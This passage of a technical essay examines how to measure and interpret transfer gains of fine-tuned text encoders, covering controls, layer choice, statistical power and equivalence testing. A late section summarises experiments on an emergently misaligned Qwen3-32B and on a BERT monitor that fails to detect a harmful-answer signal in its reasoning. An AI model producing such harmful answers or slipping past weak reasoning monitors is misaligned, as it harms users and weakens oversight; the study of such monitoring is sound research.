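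Pruksachatkun and colleagues take this correlation as a possible sign of forgetting, in which harmful first tasks erase part of what the model learned in pretraining. They suggest mixing the pretraining task into the first round of fine-tuning, or limiting how far the weights can move. The correlation is consistent with forgetting but doesn't establish it, because a first task that leaves the network hard to train would also lower both sets of scores.

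### Most fine-tuned encoders are worse starting points

In *Where to start?*, Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with RoBERTa on 22 English classification datasets, using each as both A and B and averaging over five runs. Only about one in six fine-tuned encoders was a better starting point than the original RoBERTa.

Choshen and colleagues report that five of the 22 first datasets raised the average score across all the second datasets. MNLI raised it by 2.28 points, two other inference datasets by 1.53 and 1.47, and the remaining two by less than half a point. QQP lowered it by 2.02 points, the second-worst result, which is consistent with its poor results in the earlier study.

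To test whether A helps most when it resembles B, the researchers sorted the datasets into a general collection, a group of inference tasks, and a group drawn from Twitter. The table gives the average gains.

| Group of A | B from the general collection | B about inference | B from Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General collection | −0.37 | −2.68 | −0.54 |
| Inference | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.03 |
| Twitter | −0.40 | −2.39 | +0.53 |

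Similarity between the first and second datasets helped somewhat. For inference and Twitter targets, encoders fine-tuned on datasets from the same group did best. But inference datasets helped the general collection twice as much as they helped one another. The gains were also far from symmetric. Dataset A could help B when B did not help A, which a symmetric measure of similarity can't explain.

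Choshen and colleagues then fitted a formula that knows nothing about particular pairs:

gain ≈ (b + t) × t′

In the formula, b is a number for the first dataset, and t and t′ are two numbers for the second. Its mean squared error was 4.2, compared with 9.6 when it was fitted to shuffled gains. Much of the pattern therefore comes from some datasets generally helping others and some generally being easier to improve. A gain on B after fine-tuning on MNLI is only weak evidence that the two share a task, since MNLI helps with many tasks.

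Training a linear head on a frozen encoder takes little compute and can identify good sources. The researchers trained one for MNLI on each encoder and compared its score with the encoder's average gain after full training on other datasets. The correlation was 0.78 for their own encoders and 0.66 for the 66 encoders they had downloaded. The rank correlations were only 0.46 and 0.51, so the linear head's score probably distinguishes very good sources from poor ones better than it orders the rest. Among the 66, using only the encoder with the highest linear-head score scored as much as 12 points lower on one second dataset than trying them all. Trying the top three scored at most 1.62 points lower on any of the 14 datasets tested.

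The score on A predicted results on other datasets much less well. Twenty encoders fine-tuned on MNLI with different random seeds scored between 86.5 and 87.5 on MNLI, but their averages on the general collection ranged from 74.5 to 79, and the two scores were not correlated. A transfer test on one fine-tuned encoder can therefore be misleading about what fine-tuning on A usually does.

As the number of examples from A rose from 50 to 3,200, the gains from two good sources and the losses from two bad ones both grew. Pruksachatkun and colleagues had found no consistent effect of this kind. Gains shrank as B's training set grew, presumably because the pretrained encoder could learn more of what it needed from B. MNLI was the best source for RoBERTa, BERT and T5, but other sources that worked well for one of these models did not reliably work well for another.

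### Simple tasks reused for coreference

In *Reverse Probing*, Anikina, Binder and colleagues (2025) tested whether encoders fine-tuned on other, mostly simpler tasks provide useful features for coreference resolution, which is finding the words that refer to the same thing. They froze each version of BERT-base and trained the upper part of a coreference model on its output. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs, first using the last layer's vectors and then the best layer's. The T/C values are calculated from the reported scores.

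| Encoder fine-tuned on | Last layer | T/C | Best layer | T/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.95 | – | 66.40 | – |
| Paraphrases | 61.16 | −0.43 | 66.26 | −0.02 |
| Relations between entities | 52.27 | −1.44 | 62.40 | −0.54 |
| Question answering | 50.79 | −1.61 | 64.77 | −0.22 |
| Names | 35.63 | −3.33 | 61.76 | −0.63 |
| Coreference | 73.75 | – | 73.75 | – |

None of the four first tasks produced a positive transfer gain. Paraphrase detection was the most beneficial of the four, as Anikina and colleagues say, but averaged over three runs its encoder scored almost four points below plain BERT. In a single run it had been slightly ahead, at 64.32 against 64.01.

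Much of the loss was in the upper layers. For the encoder fine-tuned on names, taking the vectors from layer 6 instead of layer 12 raised the score by 26 points. Fine-tuning had evidently changed the upper layers in a way that suited names but not coreference, while useful features remained further down. This fits Merchant and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning changes the lower layers least. Testing only the last layer would have made the damage to the encoder look far worse.

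The researchers tuned the learning rate on plain BERT, which may give that model an advantage in the comparison. They also chose the best layers using the same validation data they used for the scores, so the best-layer scores are probably a little too high.

Combining encoders raised the score further. A learned weighted average of the paraphrase, name and question-answering encoders, each at its best layer, scored 69.56, compared with 68.19 for plain BERT using the same method. Each of the three encoders had done worse than BERT on its own, but together they did slightly better, so they may hold different useful features. Running three encoders also gives the coreference model more input, so a combination of three separately pretrained BERTs would be a fairer comparison.

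### Features that supervised training leaves out

Different features may predict A's labels equally well, so an encoder can do well on A with only some of them. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that an encoder trained on labels can miss features needed for B even when its training data included B.

Their example has two features and four possible points. The points (+1, 0) and (−1, 0) are labeled positive, and (0, +1) and (0, −1) are labeled negative. Each of four tasks leaves out one point. Task 1 leaves out (−1, 0), so the rule "positive if the first feature exceeds 0.5" classifies the other three correctly. In Task 3, which leaves out (0, −1), the rule has to use the second feature instead.

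A mixture of all four tasks contains every point, and no linear head can classify all of them correctly. This is the XOR problem from earlier, rotated by 45 degrees. If the points have unequal weights, the linear classifier with the fewest errors misclassifies only the rarest point, and it needs only one of the two features to do so. An encoder biased toward using few features will then learn only that one.

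If the encoder learns the first feature, a new linear head can still solve tasks 1 and 2. On task 3, the negative point has the value 0 and the positive points have the values +1 and −1, so a single threshold can't separate them. The negative point makes up half of the task and each positive point a quarter, which limits the head to 75% accuracy. An encoder trained on task 3 alone would have learned the second feature and reached 100%. Although the mixture included task 3, training on it did not push the encoder to keep the feature that task 3 needs.

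The argument assumes that the encoder keeps as few features as it can and still makes errors on the mixture after training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network able to fit the whole mixture would have to learn every feature. They think large step sizes, early stopping and penalties on large weights push real networks towards few features.

Most of their evidence comes from images. They cite experiments by other researchers in which networks were first trained on data where a superficial feature was 99% correlated with the label. New linear heads trained on balanced data then reached 94% and 81% on two datasets, compared with 97% and 90% for networks trained on the balanced data from the start. This suggests that the first networks had learned much, but not all, of what the task required.

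Other experiments joined the outputs of several networks. Four copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet from different random seeds, together scored 78.15% on ImageNet, while one wider network with about as many parameters scored 77.58%. With new linear heads on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, the four copies together scored 46.55% and the wider network scored 37.34%. The four copies had evidently learned different features that were nearly interchangeable on ImageNet but not on iNaturalist.

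Yang and colleagues obtained a similar result with a fixed training budget. Four networks trained for 100,000 steps each, with their outputs joined, scored 78.3% on ImageNet, and one network trained for 450,000 steps scored 78.4%. On iNaturalist, the four networks scored 42.9% and the single network scored 33.7%. The head on the joined outputs had four times as many features, which may explain some of the gain, since Wieting and Kiela found that wider vectors can help even when the extra features are random.

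The problem may be smaller for a fine-tuned language model, because pretraining on unlabelled text has already supplied many features that A's labels didn't select, and fine-tuning can leave them in place. Even so, the results may explain why the 20 MNLI encoders had nearly the same score on A but differed by up to 4.5 points elsewhere.

*Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) examines how sentiment classifiers transfer between domains when the encoder is frozen. It computes each text's vector once, with an encoder of up to 8 billion parameters. It then trains a small adapter on labelled texts from one domain and unlabelled texts from another, with extra loss terms that make the two domains' vectors more alike. Because the encoder is frozen, any difference in results between training methods must come from the adapter. This design can't measure T, which requires an encoder trained on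 A's labels, but it can show how much results on new texts improve when existing features are used better. If the frozen vectors don't contain a feature in usable form, as in the example with two features, the adapter can't supply it.

### What a gain can mean

A positive transfer gain shows that the encoder fine-tuned on A was more useful for B, but not why. In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) tested several possible reasons why pretraining helps protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids much as BERT predicts hidden words. They ran 370 experiments, training linear models on the frozen layers of two families of networks. Similar explanations can apply to the benefit of fine-tuning, and so to T.

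| Explanation of the gain | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture produces some useful features by chance | Give the network random weights | The random network does as well |
| Training sets the weights to a convenient scale | Shuffle the pretrained weights | The shuffled network does as well |
| Only simple features matter | Use early layers or early stages of pretraining | Early features do as well |

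The ten tests fell into three groups. One group had three tests that involved predicting a protein's local shape. On these, pretrained networks beat both the random and the shuffled ones, and scores kept rising with deeper layers, larger networks and longer pretraining, as one would expect if the tasks reuse complex features.

On five other tests, including predicting the temperature a protein can withstand and its location in the cell, pretrained networks again beat both controls. Scores usually levelled off within the first three to five layers, even in networks with more than 30, and did not keep improving with further pretraining. Fully fine-tuned networks generally scored higher, so there was still room to improve. These tasks seem to rely on simple features that the network learned early.

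Pretraining gave no clear benefit on the last two tests. In one, models trained on virus variants with one mutation had to predict whether variants with several would survive. Pretrained networks beat a plain list of the amino acids, which would usually count as successful transfer, but networks with random weights did about as well as the pretrained ones. The other test was on protein binding and had only about 400 training sequences. Pretrained networks did not beat even the plain list on it.

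Larger pretrained networks also did better on three of the five tests in the second group. On two of those three, networks with random weights improved with size by a similar proportion, so the gains there may not mean that the larger pretrained networks had learned more useful features. Li and colleagues describe the thresholds that separate the groups as arbitrary, so a task near a boundary could belong to either group.

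For T, the architecture alone can't explain a gain, because the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders share it, but a difference in scale can. If fine-tuning makes the encoder's vectors larger, a head that trains for only a few steps may learn faster from them, even though they contain no new information. Putting both sets of vectors on the same scale and training both heads until they stop improving removes this advantage. Tamkin and colleagues' results with shuffled layers suggest that having weights that are easy to train explains little of BERT's benefit from pretraining, but they did not test fine-tuning on a first dataset.

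Simple features are harder to rule out. An encoder fine-tuned on film reviews may become better at processing informal writing or long texts. That could help it classify product reviews even if it had learned nothing more about sentiment.

### Controls for a gain

To test whether A's labels matter, one can shuffle them among its texts and fine-tune another copy of the encoder with the same settings. The texts, the label frequencies and the number of training steps stay the same, but the labels no longer depend on the texts. If this encoder gains as much on B as the one trained on the unshuffled labels, the gain did not come from the labels. This control is worth running because, in the seizure study by Johny and Sankoorikal, further training on random noise reproduced most of an apparent gain.

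A poor result from shuffled labels is harder to interpret. To fit them, the encoder must memorise individual texts, which may damage features that training on real labels would have preserved. If shuffled labels give a T of −5 and real ones a T of +1, the difference of 6 greatly overstates what the real labels added. A paper should therefore report the two gains separately, along with the pretrained encoder's score.

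Fine-tuning on an unrelated dataset first tests whether the gain depends specifically on A's task. This dataset should match A in size, text length and number of classes, and ideally in the kind of text. Suppose B is a sentiment dataset and T is 6 after fine-tuning on A's sentiment labels, 1 after fine-tuning on shuffled labels and 4 after fine-tuning on the same texts labelled by subject. Real labels then seem to account for about five points, but only about two of those depend on the labels being about sentiment.

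One unrelated dataset may not be enough, because sources differ so much in general quality. Even a good A might seem to add nothing when compared with MNLI, while a mediocre A might look excellent when compared with QQP. In the results by group, for example, fine-tuning on Twitter data raised scores on other Twitter datasets by only 0.53 points over the pretrained encoder, but by about one point over encoders fine-tuned on the general collection. Using several unrelated datasets gives a range against which to judge A.

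Examples shared between A and B can also produce a gain. If B's test texts appear in A with the same labels, the encoder may have memorised the answers. If B's training texts appear in A, the encoder has in effect received more training on B. Choshen and colleagues point out that training on one half of a dataset would obviously help with the other half, even with no text in common. A and B may in effect be two halves of one dataset if they come from the same website and annotators.

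To check for overlap, one can first look for exact matches, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and then for long shared word sequences. The safest remedy is to remove the matches from A and fine-tune again. If that takes too much compute, one can compute T only on the test texts from B that have no close match in A, though the encoder may still have benefited from matches between A and B's training texts.

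Training on the same texts doesn't guarantee a gain on the second task. The name recogniser in the coreference experiments had trained on the same collection of texts as the coreference task, but it did worst of the four main sources. Anikina and colleagues also tried a name recogniser trained on a different collection, which did about equally badly, with an F1 of at most 37.83. For these two tasks, the conflict between the labels seems to have mattered far more than familiarity with the texts.

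## What a null result on the second dataset shows

A researcher who finds no transfer gain on B may conclude that the signal was in the discarded head. The reasoning would be that the original model must have learned something to do well on A, but none of it helped a fresh head on B.

### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The true transfer gain on B is zero, or too small to matter.
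2. If the fine-tuned encoder had more information usable for B than the pretrained one, this procedure would produce a transfer gain.
3. If fine-tuning on A had improved the encoder for A, the encoder would also have more information usable for B.
4. If fine-tuning did not improve the encoder for A, the signal was in the head.

The conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premise 4 is nearly true, but its wording leaves out the pretrained encoder, which supplies the features that the head uses.

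The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least support. The premise is that whatever an encoder learns from one dataset will help on another, which is what a second dataset is supposed to test. The researcher can avoid this assumption by comparing fresh heads on unseen texts from A, the control that distinguished models 1 and 2 in the invented example.

Premises 1 and 2 are about the quality of the test. Every explanation below except the first makes at least one premise false. The first is close to what the researcher meant.

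| Explanation of the null result | Check |
|---|---|
| The pretrained encoder already had what A required | Compare fresh heads on unseen texts from A |
| The new features are tied to A, or are shortcuts | Repeat that comparison on texts from A where the suspected shortcut does not predict the label |
| B does not need the new features | Use a dataset with the same labels as A but different texts |
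| B has no room for improvement | Fine-tune another encoder on B and measure the available gain C |
| Damage to other features cancelled a gain | Train a head on the outputs of both encoders joined together |
| The head read the wrong layer or used the wrong pooling | Try every layer with two pooling rules, and choose on validation data |
| Further training on B erased the head start | Freeze both encoders, or use fewer labels from B |
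| The test was too small | Calculate an interval around the transfer gain |

### Features that B cannot use

The pretrained encoder sometimes supplies a surprising amount of the task information. Uddin and colleagues had a frozen RoBERTa-large fill in a blank after each text and compared its scores for words representing the labels. This method needed no trained head and averaged 87.44% on their 11 development datasets, slightly more than their linear probe on the last layer with 512 labels. It did use some labelled data to choose prompts and calibrate the scores. Full fine-tuning scored about six points higher than this method.

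Features tied to A are a more common problem. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) trained classifiers on 38,826 documents from ISOT, a widely used fake-news collection, and tested them on the short claims in another collection, LIAR. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an AUROC of only 0.569, barely better than guessing. Two linear models did about as badly, at 0.540 and 0.562. These scores show that whatever predicts the label so well in ISOT is nearly useless in LIAR. They don't show how well a new head would have done with DistilBERT's features, because DistilBERT was tested with the head it was trained with on ISOT.

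*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports similar failures for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on fake news in Urdu and English and on sarcasm. It recommends that new datasets report text lengths for each class, because length can reveal the label. A researcher can easily test for this by training a classifier on length alone. If it predicts A's labels, the researcher needs to repeat the comparison of fresh heads on A with texts matched for length. If an encoder's gain then disappears, the encoder has learned a shortcut. The shortcut is still in the encoder, so this explanation contradicts the conclusion about the head as much as any other explanation of the gain does.

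B may also involve a different task. In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025), an image network trained on a task with dogs and cats did remarkably well, without any retraining, on two tasks pairing an animal with a bed. With the same features, it did slightly worse than guessing on two tasks about coffee until its output layer was trained on the new labels.

Two datasets with the same label names can differ in this way too. Wu (2027), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, compared four collections of recorded baby cries and found 349 groups of identical recordings whose labels differed between collections. In 292 of these groups, the disagreement was about whether the baby was hungry. An encoder that had perfectly learned how one collection labels hunger would score poorly on another. Wu also warns that a score for transfer between datasets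 reflects training-set size, class frequencies, difficulty and the choice of settings as well as the quality of the representation.

A lack of room for improvement on B is easier to detect, because the available gain C is then close to zero. When the test includes further training, Choshen and colleagues found that the choice of starting encoder makes little difference on some second datasets, and that trying one representative fine-tuned encoder is enough to identify them. An encoder fine-tuned on MNLI would be a sensible choice, because it helped on many datasets in their experiments.

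The EEG study by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested frozen encoders on recordings of the brain's response to brief events. The encoders scored about 0.02 κ with or without pretraining. A small network trained on the task's labels reached 0.26, so a better encoder could have scored far higher, and a ceiling effect can't explain the null result.

### Gains that the head does not find

A transfer gain is a net figure, so it can be zero even when the encoder has learned something useful for B. For example, fine-tuning on A might lead the fresh head to correct 40 of its former mistakes on B's test texts but make 40 new ones. The new mistakes could come from distorted features, or from A's labels merging classes that B keeps apart, as part-of-speech tagging did with prepositions.

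A null result can hide a gain if fine-tuning adds some useful information to the encoder's vectors but removes other useful information. Conditional probing can reveal this gain by training one head on the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders' vectors joined together. Because wider vectors can improve results by themselves, the fairest baseline is a head trained on the pretrained vectors joined to those of an encoder fine-tuned on shuffled labels.

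The choice of layer can change a probe's score by as much as the gains under discussion. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, probed the layers of pretrained encoders in 383 combinations of model, dataset and settings. The best layer beat the last one by 3.0 points on average, and the last layer was the best in fewer than a quarter of cases. The best layer also depended on pooling. Across all their models, it was in the first third of the network in 61% of runs with mean pooling and late in the network in 67% of runs with first-token pooling.

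The 3-point gain is somewhat overstated, because the highest of a dozen noisy scores is biased upward. A method that picked the layer from the geometry of unlabelled vectors gained 1.2 points. Still, if fine-tuning on A has moved a useful feature from layer 12 to layer 9, a comparison of last layers could show no gain or even a loss. The layer should be chosen separately for each encoder, using validation texts from B.

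Pooling can hide information that depends on one spot in the input. In *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) tested probes on frozen language models trained on DNA. The probes recovered 95% to 100% of the fine-tuned score for recognising promoters, the regions where a cell starts reading a gene. Promoter signals often extend over the whole sequence. For splice sites, where a few letters mark the exact place to cut, the probes recovered only 60% to 88%. Other pooling rules changed the scores considerably but didn't close the gap. Datta and colleagues found signs of the missing information in single tokens and middle layers. The percentages are approximate because most of the fine-tuned scores came from other publications.

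The same caution applies to tests of a model's own answers. Rubin and colleagues reported 89.6% accuracy for OLMo 3 32B when they disturbed a sentence at the network's first layer. With an equally strong disturbance at layer 6, the model was right only 37.7% of the time, so someone who had tried only layer 6 would have badly underestimated it.

### A difference that full fine-tuning hid

Many researchers train the encoder further on B instead of freezing it, which gives the pretrained encoder a chance to catch up. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (Estève, Servan and colleagues, 2026) shows how completely it can do so. The study pretrained several copies of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, on different selections of French text, using the same amount of computing time for each. Some selections were random, while others favoured sentences that made the overall mix of words more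 varied.

They then tested the encoders on six tasks. The table gives average scores over five training runs for MEDIA and MultiATIS++, two tasks that involve labelling the words of a sentence.

| Task and amount of pretraining text | Frozen: random text | Frozen: diverse text | Fully fine-tuned: random text | Fully fine-tuned: diverse text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIA, about 150 million words | 51.9 | 61.5 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
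| MEDIA, about 240 million words | 59.7 | 61.7 | 82.7 | 82.5 |
| MEDIA, about 400 million words | 60.3 | 59.1 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| MultiATIS++, about 150 million words | 80.2 | 84.3 | 92.5 | 93.3 |
| MultiATIS++, about 240 million words | 84.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| MultiATIS++, about 400 million words | 84.0 | 84.5 | 92.1 | 91.8 |

When the encoders were trained on 150 million words and then frozen, the one trained on diverse text scored 9.6 points higher on MEDIA than the one trained on random text. After full fine-tuning, the two had the same score. Across all six tasks, Estève and colleagues found "no clear signal" about which kind of text was better once the encoder could change. They suggest that fine-tuning filled the gaps in word knowledge left by training on random text. MEDIA's roughly 13,700 training examples may well be enough for that.

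A researcher who had run only the full version would have concluded that the choice of text made no difference to the encoder. A researcher testing an encoder fine-tuned on A could make the same mistake, although the encoders compared here differed only in their pretraining.

The paper reports results with a frozen encoder only for the two tasks that improved markedly, and even there the advantage disappeared or reversed with 400 million words. Each selection of text also had only one pretrained encoder, so the spread over five runs doesn't include chance variation from pretraining. Still, a difference of 9.6 points is far too large to be explained by the training of the heads, whose scores varied by about 0.4.

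Further training doesn't always remove the benefit of pretraining. When Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used all their labels, the benefit was nearly as large after full fine-tuning as with a frozen encoder. It is safest to run both the frozen and the fully fine-tuned versions.

### How large a gain a test can miss

All of this assumes that the two encoders really do perform equally well on B. Suppose instead that the fine-tuned encoder is truly 2 points better and the test set has 1,000 texts. Both heads classify the same texts, so the difference in their accuracy depends only on the texts that exactly one head gets right. If these make up 10% of the test set, or 100 texts, the fine-tuned encoder's head will on average be right on 60 of them and the pretrained encoder's head on the other 40.

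The standard test for paired results of this kind is McNemar's. With b and c as the two counts, it calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and calls the difference significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. Here the average counts give (60 − 40)²/100 = 4.0, which only just passes. Chance will push many samples below the threshold. The test's power, the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size, is about 52%. A power of 80%, the usual minimum, requires about 1,950 texts.

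Power also depends on how often exactly one of the two heads is right. With the same 1,000 texts and the same gain of 2 points, power is about 89% if this happens on 4% of the texts, but only 29% if it happens on 20%. If fine-tuning has changed the encoder a lot, the predictions of the old and new encoders' heads will probably differ more often, and a gain of the same size will be harder to detect.

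Small tests are common in language research. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that each GLUE test set could detect with 80% power. For MRPC, which has 1,725 test examples, this was 1.62 points, but the average claimed improvement was 0.63. For SST-2, with 1,821 examples, the figures were 1.02 and 0.57. The paper estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons it collected had adequate power.

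Low power also distorts positive results. When a test can detect only large differences, most of the real gains it detects are ones that chance has exaggerated. If journals publish only these, researchers planning a transfer test will overestimate the likely gain and choose too small a test set. Card and colleagues recommend estimating power before the experiment, under a range of plausible gains, and advise against calculating it afterwards from the observed difference.

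### Testing for the absence of a gain

A non-significant difference is a poor basis for claiming that two encoders are equally good. A confidence interval is more informative. If the heads in the example score the same but disagree on 10% of the texts, the standard error is √(0.10/1,000), or 1 point. The 90% confidence interval for the transfer gain is then about ±1.6 points, so a gain of 1 point is well within it.

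Equivalence testing turns such an interval into a decision. Before the experiment, the researcher sets a margin within which a difference wouldn't matter. The researcher then runs two tests, one to see whether the data rule out a gain above the margin and one to see whether they rule out an equally large loss. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the encoders count as equivalent. This happens exactly when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The example passes with a margin of 2 points but fails with a margin of 1 point.

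An equivalence test is hard to pass because the observed difference is rarely zero, even when the true difference is zero. The example would need roughly 8,600 test texts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point, assuming no true difference.

Published null results often fail an equivalence test. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) applied such tests to null findings from a large replication project in cancer biology and found 11 cases with no evidence for either the absence or the presence of an effect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which studies a benchmark for language models that agree too readily with their users, labels one comparison on 196 items a "confirmed null" within 4.5 points and another, with fewer items and a bound of 15.2 points, "unresolved".

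Estève and colleagues report both kinds of result, and "no clear signal" describes both. On MEDIA with 150 million words, the fully fine-tuned encoders differed by 0.0 points, and the reported spreads imply a 90% interval of roughly ±0.4, which nearly rules out a difference of half a point. On PAWS-X, a paraphrase task, the encoder trained on about 230 million words of diverse text scored 3.7 points higher than its random counterpart. But one of the two scores varied so much between runs that the interval is about −1 to +9, which rules out very little.

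For the preposition tasks discussed earlier, the transfer gain was 0.78 points on 457 test items. If the two classifiers disagreed on 10% of those items, the 90% interval would be about ±2.4 points. The available gain was 1.83 points, so the result is consistent with both no transfer and full transfer.

When there is no obvious margin for an equivalence test, a researcher might choose one because the data satisfy it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids this by reporting the smallest margin at which its test would succeed. In the example, that margin is 1.6 points, and readers can decide whether a gain of that size would matter.

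### Variation between training runs

The intervals from test texts treat the two encoders as fixed. Fine-tuning on A again with a different random seed gives a different encoder, which may transfer better or worse. More test texts don't reduce this variation. If each fine-tuning run gets its own test sample, the variance of a method's average score over n runs is

(σ² + v)/n

where σ² is the variance between runs and v the variance from the choice of test items. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive this and use it to calculate how many runs a claim of equivalence needs. A larger test set shrinks only v. If all runs share one test set, as they usually do, the variation between their scores is enough to assess the difference on that test set, but not on other texts.

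Knopov and Shvai's example is an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs each. The average AUROCs differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not show equivalence. They found that, with that much variation between runs, a test with two runs per method would show equivalence only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance of showing equivalence would require twelve runs per method.

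The 20 MNLI encoders of Choshen and colleagues give a rough figure for text. Their averages on other datasets ranged from 74.5 to 79, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.2 points if the averages are normally distributed. A researcher would need about six fine-tuning runs on A to get a 90% interval of ±1 point from this source of variation alone.

Claims about transfer in general also need many datasets. Uddin and colleagues planned to show that their frozen system was no more than 0.5 points worse than full fine-tuning. On six held-out datasets with 512 labels, it was ahead on average, but the 90% interval ran from −0.74 to +1.80, so the test failed. Testing on more texts from the same six datasets would not have narrowed the interval much, because the result varied between datasets.

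### How far a null should change one's mind

Suppose someone thinks before the experiment that a gain of 2 points and no gain at all are equally likely. Let π be the prior probability of the gain. A test at the 5% level comes out null 95% of the time when there is no gain, so after a null result the probability of a gain is:

π(1 − power) / [π(1 − power) + (1 − π) × 0.95]

With π = 0.5 and a power of 50%, this is 0.25/0.725, so the null result lowers the probability from 50% to about 34%. With a power of 80% it would fall to 17%, and with 95% to 5%. Someone who had good reason to expect the gain, and started at 80%, would still give it a probability of 68% after a null result from the test with 50% power.

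This calculation uses only the fact that the result wasn't significant and ignores the size of the observed difference. With a standard error of 1 point, an observed difference of exactly zero is about seven times as likely if there is no gain as if the gain is 2 points. Starting from even odds, the probability of the gain falls to about 12%. An observed difference of 1 point isn't significant either, but it is halfway between the two hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds. If a paper reports only "no significant gain", readers can't tell which of these results it found.

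The factor of seven is a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For its confirmed null, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* reports a Bayes factor of 11.9 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor always depends on the alternative hypothesis. If the alternative is a gain of half a point, an observed zero in the example is hardly evidence against it.

### A null result that a later experiment overturned

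A null result also depends on the classifier. Two 2026 posts on the forum LessWrong give an example of a null classifier result, although it involved no second dataset and no comparison between a pretrained and a fine-tuned encoder.

The experiments used Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which makes the model give harmful answers on other subjects too. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer. *bert is only very slightly better than regex as a cot monitor* tested whether a classifier could predict a harmful answer from the reasoning alone. It collected several responses to each of a set of legal and security questions and kept only the questions that produced both harmful and acceptable answers.

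Some questions lead to harmful answers more often than others, and the reasoning mentions the subject, so a classifier can do better than chance by recognising the question. To measure this effect, the author shuffled the labels among the responses to each question and trained a classifier on the shuffled labels, which gave a baseline AUROC of 0.569. A fine-tuned ModernBERT reached 0.599 and a simple word-count model 0.591. Another ModernBERT, trained to find only what the word counts had missed, scored 0.501. The author concluded that the reasoning contained no hidden signal about the answer.

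The follow-up, *prefilling an emergently misaligned model with reasoning traces that produced misaligned answers*, gave the reasoning back to the model. For each of 300 questions, the author took one piece of reasoning that had led to a harmful answer and one that had led to an acceptable answer. The model then continued from each of them four times. It gave harmful answers 65.2% of the time after the first kind and 54.3% after the second, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. (The post describes the increase as 7.9%, but these rates differ by 10.9 points.)

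Only the reasoning differed between the two conditions, so the text did contain a signal that ModernBERT had not found. ModernBERT may have missed it because the signal depends on the question. When the author inserted reasoning from a different question, the rates for the two kinds of reasoning were almost the same, at 69.9% and 70.1%. A classifier trained on many questions at once learns features they share, and there may be few here.

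The signal is also weak. The model often gives different answers after identical reasoning, which limits how well any classifier can perform. A difference of 10.9 points implies that even a perfect classifier of the text could reach an AUROC of only about 0.7 when comparing responses to the same question. ModernBERT's failure is therefore less surprising, but it was still wrong to conclude that there was no signal.

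The author planned to use a linear probe on the model's hidden states next. There is some reason for optimism, because Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found that such a probe predicted unsafe final answers significantly better than every method they tried that used the text of the reasoning.

### What a well-run null establishes

A careful null result sets an upper bound on the transfer gain. In the example with 1,000 test texts and equal scores, the gain is below 1.6 points with 95% confidence, before allowing for variation between fine-tuning runs. If fine-tuning on B adds 15 points, the encoder fine-tuned on A provides at most about a tenth of the available gain. This rules out a large benefit, which is useful to know when deciding whether to reuse the encoder.

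The bound holds for one encoder, one layer and pooling rule, one family of classifiers and one pair of datasets. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues similarly limit what they conclude from their strongest null result. When they gave each head standard measurements of the EEG signal alongside the encoder's features, the average benefit of pretraining fell from 0.070 to 0.002 κ. The benefit was equivalent to zero, within their margin of 0.02, in all five main groups of tasks. They conclude that, for the heads they tested, the pretrained features and the standard measurements largely overlap in what they can predict, and they explicitly leave open whether the encoders contain other information.
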